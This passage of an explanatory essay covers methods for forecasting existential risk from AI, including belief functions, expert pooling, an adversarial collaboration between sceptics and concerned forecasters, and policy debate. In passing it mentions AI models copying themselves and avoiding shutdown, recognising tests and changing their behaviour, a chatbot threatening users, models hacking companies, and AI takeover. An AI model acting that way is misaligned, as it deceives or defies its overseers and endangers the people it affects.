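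This objection is serious for extinction, where plausible estimates cover several orders of magnitude. It also gives forecasters a reason to state their own average, because readers who have to work it out themselves could get very different answers. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar complaint about the word "remote". If it covers everything from zero to 10%, a reader may take it to mean 5% when the analyst meant one in a million.

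When betting, many people treat a range of possible probabilities differently from its average. In the economist Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies that blue is more likely than red. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this aversion to unknown odds as a fallacy, and say that caution should affect the decision but not the estimate. Other theorists think the choices are reasonable and that a single probability is the wrong way to describe what these people believe.

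### Sets of probabilities

These theorists represent an opinion as a set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. The set can be pictured as a committee whose members each hold a precise view. If a coin has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses, all the members put the chance of heads at roughly 50%. Their answers cover the whole range from 0% to 100% when nobody has tossed the coin.

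A set of probabilities can avoid assumptions that a single number requires. In an earlier example, three safeguards each had a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand if the failures are independent. Someone who doesn't know how the failures are connected can say only that the chance is between 0% and 10%, because choosing a single figure in that range means assuming something about the connection.

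But sets of probabilities can make it hard to learn from evidence. If a committee's estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and a finding has a likelihood ratio of three, the new range is 0.3% to 43%, more than twice as wide in percentage points. The range closes only when the evidence is strong enough to push both ends close to 0% or both close to 100%. A committee that starts with a range of 0% to 100% never narrows it, however much evidence arrives. Peter Walley, a statistician who helped develop the theory, accepts this as the result of starting from complete ignorance, and recommends starting with a slightly narrower range in practical work.

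Sets also complicate decisions. Elga imagines two bets on the untossed coin. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet on its own has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so the committee can't agree that either is worth taking, and someone who follows it might refuse both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some decision rules for sets forbid refusing both, as Elga later acknowledged, though those rules have odd consequences in other cases.

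Forecasts given as ranges are also hard to score. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a group of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower figures and the sum of the upper ones. A forecaster who gives 0.1% to 20% for each of a hundred events passes if anywhere from one to 20 of them happen, and one who always says 0% to 100% cannot fail. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary scoring rule gives forecasters a strict incentive to report their true range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents a way round this. The person who will use the forecast first tells the forecaster how they might turn a range into a decision, for example by averaging it or by preparing for the worst case, and a random draw then picks the method used for scoring. This still requires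 someone to observe the outcome, so it can't be used for extinction.

### The die with three hidden sides

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends using two measures, belief and plausibility, for AI risk. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), Denœux traces them to a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer turned into a general account of evidence in a 1976 book.

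Lohn explains the terms with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or 17%. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Two sides definitely have no star, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. Ignorance is the difference between plausibility and belief.

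Neither figure is a probability. To estimate that, someone could note that a third of the visible sides have stars and say 33%.

Lohn writes such a view as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The three add up to one. For the die the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts it into a probability with the formula

C ÷ (C + N),

which gives 1/3 for the die.

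Triplets could reveal agreement that probabilities hide. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics had put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group had put it at 25%. Lohn shows that the sceptics' view could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The formula gives 0.1% for the first and 25% for the second, yet both groups have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe and how much nobody knows. (Lohn thinks these particular groups probably did differ in belief as well.)

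### Testing the conversion

This reconciliation depends on the formula, which leaves ignorance out. It assumes in effect that the hidden sides of the die resemble the visible ones. The more usual method, which *The Generalized Pignistic Transformation* calls classical, splits the ignorance evenly among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the probability is C + I ÷ 2. The two methods can give very different results:

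| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's formula | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

Lohn presents the first two triplets as different ways to mean 25%. But someone who knows almost nothing has little reason to prefer 25% to 50%, and three parts in a thousand of evidence against catastrophe hardly changes that. The formula does worse with the third triplet, which contains some evidence for catastrophe and none against. It makes catastrophe certain, and would do so even if the evidence for catastrophe were one part in a million.

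The sceptics' triplet is also hard to believe. If the unknown half is split evenly, the triplet implies a probability of 25%, not 0.1%. People who would bet at 0.1% must think the half they call unknown contains almost no danger. They are therefore confident about it, and "ignorance" seems the wrong word. Most of the original disagreement remains.

*Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) points out that people use belief functions largely to avoid treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, and that splitting ignorance evenly brings that assumption back. The answer then depends on how someone divides the possibilities, as it does with a flat prior. In an example from Denœux, an investor who treats three economic scenarios as equally likely prefers one stock to another because its average payoff is higher, 41 to 40.3. If the investor splits the first scenario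 in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and treats all four as equally likely, the second stock has the higher average, 42.5 to 36.25.

So a triplet doesn't determine a probability unless someone adds an assumption about the unknown part. Lohn acknowledges that nobody can work out a forecaster's triplet from a published probability of 25% without asking at least one more question.

### Combining two experts

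Lohn also uses triplets to combine opinions. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that there will be none, and expert B's figures are 20% and 80%. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first step is to multiply each part of A's triplet by each part of B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 |
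| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 0.71, which gives 0.042 for catastrophe, 0.958 for no catastrophe and 0 for ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03, 0.68 and 0.29. Belief in catastrophe is low under both rules, but its plausibility is 4.2% under Dempster's rule and 32% under Yager's. Yager's rule makes more sense if the experts disagree because neither knows enough.

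The result depends even more on what the experts mean by 15% and 20%. If they have no evidence against catastrophe and treat the rest as unknown, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it gives the same answer here as Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%. Relative to that prior, both experts have found evidence against catastrophe, and two independent pieces of such evidence lower the probability more than one does.

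But the experts may have started much lower. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start by giving a country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both would presumably go higher. Bayes' rule gives 84% if the two discoveries are independent. If Lohn's experts had both started at 5% and independently found reasons to go up to 15% and 20%, the combined figure would be 46%. The same two estimates can therefore justify 4% or 46%, depending on a prior that the triplets don't include.

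Both rules also require the experts' evidence to be independent. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers, and many have discussed them with each other. If ten people read one article and all say 15%, Dempster's rule treats them as ten independent sources and puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in 34 million. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to sum to one. With this method, the combined estimate stays at 15% for the ten readers and is 17.4% for experts A and B.

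### Zadeh's two doctors

Dempster's rule can produce absurd answers when experts disagree strongly. The R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through the best-known case, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. A second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the rest of the weight as conflict and scales up what is left, so the combined result gives the tumour 100%.

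The same could happen with AI. If one expert is 99% sure of permanent disempowerment, another is 99% sure that humanity will be fine, and both give extinction 1%, Dempster's rule gives extinction a belief of 100%. Yager's rule would give it 0.01% and assign the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

The 100% belief in a tumour arises partly because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each admits a 1% chance of being completely unreliable, that belief falls to about 1.5%. Lohn's practice of reducing an expert's certainty to allow for unreliability therefore helps, but small changes to the inputs still have a huge effect on the answer. Lohn calls the variety of combination rules, and the strange results they can give, an important shortcoming.

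### Whether belief answers the right question

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, the computer scientist Pearl (1990) makes the more basic objection that a belief function gives the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas people usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace part of a circuit wants to know how likely the part is to be faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the failure. A government deciding what to do about AI likewise needs to know how likely a disaster is. A 0.1% chance that the evidence proves there will be a disaster is compatible with a small chance of disaster or a large one.

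Belief functions also can't express some ordinary kinds of ignorance. Suppose two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing and nobody knows whether they would fail together. Pearl shows that no belief function can represent this, although a set of probabilities can.

Shafer defends the theory by appealing to model cases, above all that of a witness who may be unreliable. In Lohn's example with two witnesses, Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, so discarding that possibility is justified. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's. The remaining 12.5% is ignorance, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence of innocence. Forecasters of AI risk are less like these witnesses, because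 they mostly offer opinions about shared evidence and nobody knows how reliable they are.

Lohn quotes Pearl's praise of belief functions as "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But in the next sentence of the abstract, Pearl says that the available methods for turning the evidence into sensible decisions cannot use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods do at least as well.

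There is also no record of how accurate such forecasts are. Lohn knows of no earlier attempt to apply belief and plausibility to AI risk, and admits that they might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had far more practice with those. They could also be more accurate if experts find it easier to judge the strength of evidence than the chance of an outcome. Lohn mainly wants to communicate more clearly, but the figures could also confuse the public. A campaigner could use the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to announce that catastrophe is 99.7% plausible, and an AI company could use the same triplet to reply that belief in it is only 0.1%.

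Lohn's practical proposal is much easier to defend than the arithmetic. Policymakers would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Friedman and Zeckhauser could accept these questions, since the answers would supplement the single number. An expert who says 5% could add that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, that the case against it relies on safeguards nobody has tested on more capable systems, and that a year of research might move the figure to 2% or 15%.

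## Whether future developments could raise confidence

An expert who says 5% now, and expects a year of research to move the figure to either 2% or 15%, has also implied how likely each result is. As with the analysts who briefed Obama, the average of the possible later estimates has to equal the present one. Here that means a 23% chance of 15% and a 77% chance of 2%:

0.23 × 15% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 5%.

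The expert's estimate will probably fall. But the expert can't lower it in advance, because the less likely move upwards would be much larger.

### How far a forecaster can expect to move

The same rule limits how likely a large increase can be. Someone who sees a 10% chance of later estimating the risk at 5% must already put it at 0.5% or more (a tenth of 5%), even if all their other possible later estimates are zero. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that a sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't see more than a 10% chance of later exceeding 1%. Large falls can be much more likely. A forecaster at 20% could, without contradiction, see a 75% chance of dropping to 10% and a 25% chance of rising to 50%.

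A very low estimate will seem stable whether or not it has a sound basis, so its stability is a poor reason to trust it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would expect their estimate to move by only 0.2 percentage points on average if they learned for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, compared with 32 points for someone at 20%.

### Two months of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other people who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy,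 which funded the study, recommended some of them.

Participants spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics read the case for worrying about AI, and most also questioned experts about it in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

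The study's participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition excludes most kinds of permanent disempowerment, so the figures may understate how high participants thought existential risk was overall.

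| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this slight convergence had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six gave the political response to AI risk as their reason. Another now thought an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

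Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, including that the groups hadn't understood each other. But when asked for the best arguments on each side, the groups gave similar lists. Both said, for example, that the sceptical case relied on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everybody. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side left out the concerned group's argument that survival also requires many things to go right.

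The study calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers never directly asked participants whether the other group understood them, and some participants said without being asked that it didn't.

### The search for a decisive question

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, some short-term question should be a good crux, one whose answer would bring their estimates closer together. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

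The best crux, or question whose answer could narrow the disagreement, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant by how much the answer should reduce their disagreement.

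| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Using a 22% chance of a yes, a compromise between the two forecasts, the study estimates that the gap would shrink to 21.48 points, or by about 5% on a logarithmic measure of disagreement. A plain weighted average of the gaps in the table gives 21.7 points. Either way, the best question the groups could find would remove only about one point out of 23. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. The expected gap shrinks only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried.

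By Yael's own probabilities, the gap wouldn't shrink at all:

0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7.

This follows from the rule about averages. Yael can't expect evidence to move her estimate towards Blake's, and Blake's will hardly move. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake giving a yes a lower probability than Yael does. A crux works well when two people disagree strongly about what will happen but agree about what it would mean, so that the answer shows that one of them was wrong.

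In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but they agree that catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. By 2030 they would therefore agree almost completely. The real participants mostly disagreed about what events would mean for the risk as well as about whether they would happen.

Individual estimates could still move a fair amount. For a typical concerned participant, the most informative question was about as useful as one with a 20% chance of lowering an estimate of 25% to 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to 30%. That is an average change of about 8 points, close to the 7 points in the first imagined briefing about Abbottabad. The researchers didn't ask how several answers together would change participants' estimates, so the total movement by 2030 could be larger.

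Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the typical XPT superforecaster's estimate reached at least 5%. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates. The median sceptic would not respond to the safety researchers' change at all. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. Participants presumably thought that if people they trust had changed their minds, there would probably be a good reason.

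The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a separate search for informative questions, based on interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then judged the resulting questions. The new questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But even the best question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, was only 6.3% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction.

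### Longer horizons and different worldviews

The two groups agreed more about the long run. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median forecast date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve slowly, and they thought societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

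The researchers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in average well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in that time | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over the thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes and the sceptics gave 30%. These estimates are close mostly because they count less extreme outcomes, and the longer horizon adds only a little. For the period up to 2100, the groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five for the broader outcomes. The groups still disagree about whether AI will wipe people out this century, and nobody can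 check a forecast for the year 3023.

The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of predicted events rarely happen. Concerned participants started from what humans did to less intelligent species, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and concerned participants to the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

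Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about whether this is a difference in worldview. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another replied that predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. Rosenberg and colleagues haven't tested whether the difference appears in other debates. If it does, a few new facts about AI are unlikely to remove it.

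The study had only 22 participants, and after allowing for chance, most of its questions weren't clearly better or worse than the others. People may also be bad at predicting how much an event will change their estimates. The concerned group mostly expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet the political response to AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

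### Who has changed their mind since

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved.

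About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% gave an answer more than a point higher and 11% more than a point lower. One point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so participants who stayed within it could still have changed their views substantially. Because answers moved in both directions, the averages also conceal a lot of disagreement about what the past year showed. The scale measures impact, whether good or bad, so someone could move from 7 to 9 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases.

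The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, which should produce more repeated answers to compare. Asking the same people about existential risk each year would test responsiveness even better.

Some well-known people have also become more worried, including the mathematician Gowers, who describes the change in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). In a recorded conversation in January 2025, Gowers told Yudkowsky that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now thinks that people who know the subject answered such objections long ago. Gowers became more worried partly because of a colleague's decision to leave mathematics for AI safety, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, and disturbing details of a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, but remains "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position.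 Much of this change came from paying attention to old arguments, and only some from new evidence.

Paul Christiano, who had been worried about AI for much longer, said in September 2026 that there was now a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). He is one of the five researchers whose change of mind would have reassured the concerned group, and it doesn't sound as if he has halved his estimate. But "meaningful" isn't a number, so we can't tell how much his estimate has changed.

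A few public statements are a poor guide to the general trend in experts' estimates, because a famous researcher's alarm makes the news, while a researcher whose estimate falls from 10% to 7% probably doesn't mention it.

### What different developments would change

Future events could improve the evidence without bringing people together, or the reverse. These are rough judgements:

| Development | Evidence | Range of opinion |
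|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | Better, especially on how people respond | Could narrow or widen |
| Proof that a safety method works | Much better | Much narrower |
| Proof that a safety method fails | Somewhat better | Probably wider |
| Years of powerful AI without disaster | Better for AI of that capability | Slowly narrower |
| A reliable way to measure AI motives | Much better | Probably narrower |
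| Answers to the questions for 2030 | Better on the speed of progress | Little change |

**A serious accident** is fairly likely. LEAP's experts give a 62% chance that AI will cause an accident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if one does happen by then, they think it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

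Smaller disasters could also give forecasters a track record. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the new Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to 10% of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford suggests that the smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks", since people can observe them. That would work for asteroids, but for AI somebody would first have to show that small accidents and existential catastrophes have related causes.

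People also disagree about how an accident should change estimates of the risk. The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction more than twice as likely with a certain kind of warning event as without it. A reader objected that a warning could reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group estimated the chance of catastrophe if there were two accidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% when they spent about an hour on the question, with individual answers in the longer exercise ranging from 6% to 90%.

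**Proof that a safety method works** would do the most to narrow the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. If most people who had studied the matter carefully agreed on a theoretical solution to controlling advanced AI, the concerned group's median estimate would drop to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. But both groups gave this only a 5% chance by 2030, and experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether it had happened. Proof that a method fails is less informative, because another method might work. It would also probably raise the concerned group's estimates more than the sceptics'.

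**Years without disaster** would be reassuring only if disaster had been possible during them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that powerful AI is dangerous, with a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. After ten years without a catastrophe, the probability that it is dangerous falls to 13%, and after thirty to about 5%. But if the danger begins only at a level of capability that AI hasn't reached, those years are equally likely whether or not powerful AI is dangerous, and the probability stays at 20%.

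Human survival to 2050 would also do little to resolve the disagreement between the XPT groups. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by then at 0.03% and the AI experts put it at 1.1%, so survival is only 1.01 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

**A reliable way to measure AI motives** would address one of the main disagreements. Sceptics in the collaboration thought only a small share of the goals an AI might have would lead it to harm people, while concerned participants thought most would, because people might interfere or use resources the AI wants. A model can now recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, so good behaviour doesn't establish what its goals are. Both groups would have reason to trust a method that could identify a model's goals whether or not it knew it was being tested. Sceptics wanted demonstrations instead of theory,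 and several concerned participants said a deep understanding of how models work would reassure them.

Even this might leave a large gap. Many sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone even if it had that goal. If a panel of superforecasters became almost sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 0.75%. The concerned group's estimate wouldn't change, because its members already expect such technology or think AI could cause extinction without it.

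The questions for 2030 are mostly about capabilities and policy, and the collaboration's participants expected many of the answers to have little effect on their risk estimates. Mathematics is an example. In LEAP's first report, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. This happened in November 2026. Yet when the participants considered whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, the sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't.

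By 2030 it should be clearer which group forecasts AI better over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in the group's estimate for 2100.

### Evidence that divides people or comes too late

More evidence can increase disagreement if people draw opposite conclusions from it. The 22 participants in the collaboration considered how their estimates of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four would not change them. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Rosenberg and colleagues expect that learning whether such growth occurs would increase disagreement by about 5% for the median pair of participants.

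People may also disagree about whether an event has happened. One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior", a term that covered autonomous hacking. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 were trying to complete an exercise that people had set them. Sceptics and worried forecasters could therefore disagree about whether the break-ins were a warning or only obedience.

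The most persuasive evidence could arrive too late to act on. The reader who doubted the value of warning events added that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding them. Even very clear warnings might not persuade everyone. If AI killed large numbers of people twice by 2030, with more deaths the second time, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

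## What a low-confidence forecast can justify

Governments have to make decisions about AI while the evidence on existential risk is thin and informed estimates differ more than a hundredfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore the estimates when making those decisions. Their critics reply that this amounts to betting that the risk is low.

### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that acts on a probability owes the public an explanation because citizens have to live with the result, whereas people can ignore someone else's odds for the Kentucky Derby. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Any particular probability of extinction from AI is such a belief, since forecasters have no comparable past cases and no reliable theory.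 So a government shouldn't use such a probability to justify restrictions like a ban on open models, which anyone can download and run.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply Friedman and Zeckhauser's three attributes and find that forecasts of existential risk from AI do badly on two, the evidence and the range of opinion. They don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts, and they would let forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects inform lower-stakes policies.

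Governments could do very little if they applied the principle strictly. They bar companies from selling a new medicine until tests show that it is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this rule rests on a long record of harmful drugs and that few people object to it. But governments also act on disputed forecasts, as Obama did when he ordered the Abbottabad raid. According to a history quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), early research on the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

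Narayanan and Kapoor have since taken a more graduated position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say a measure needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. Their concern about responsibility is a reason not to restrict AI companies just because criminals might misuse their products. It counts much less against rules to stop a company from losing control of its own system, because the company would be directly responsible for the harm.

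The strength of the argument from legitimacy also depends on which belief a policy requires. Reasonable people can reject an estimate of 10%, but they will find it harder to reject the weaker claim that the risk might not be negligible, because that takes confidence in a very low figure, which has no better support. The argument is therefore weak against measures that make sense across most of the range of estimates, and strong only against those that require the risk to be high.

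### Whether doing nothing is neutral

A government that lets companies build ever more capable AI exposes everyone to whatever risk there is. That policy also relies on the belief that the risk is low enough to accept, which reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. They say low estimates of the risk would need the same scrutiny if someone used them to justify restrictions.

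This reply assumes that restricting people needs more justification than leaving them exposed to danger. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life under international human rights law obliges states to act against threats to life, including a possible threat of extinction from AI. If they are right, a state has to justify inaction too. But they acknowledge that no such legal framework for AI exists yet, and a duty to act doesn't determine how much a state must do.

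Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, though they don't recommend doing nothing. A reader of their essay asked how anyone could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. They later argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one leak or flaw could affect everybody, and that only those companies' staff would have the access needed for safety research. These arguments are plausible, but they also concern an unprecedented situation and have no track record.

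Some critics would dismiss low-confidence forecasts, especially those that look more than about ten years ahead, and concentrate on harms people can already see, such as scams. A time limit wouldn't exclude every alarming forecast, since Hubinger's covers only the next decade. More importantly, dismissing a forecast of 10% doesn't show that the true risk is close to zero, so a government that plans as if it were zero is relying on another poorly supported number.

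### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting introduces a bias, because the available evidence tends to leave out some kinds of risk. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users in 2023. Researchers can also measure a model's behavior in a laboratory more easily than its effects on society. And nobody can observe an unprecedented disaster in advance; the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

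They also point out that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote three such calls and invite readers to guess who made them. The quotes come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress.

The comparison shows that such calls can be insincere or mistaken, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and the evidence for extinction from AI is much weaker. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Anyone who argues from history has to choose between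 tobacco and encryption as the precedent, which is another version of the reference class problem.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules limit how developers go about it and often require them to document it, as rules requiring nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such policies, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

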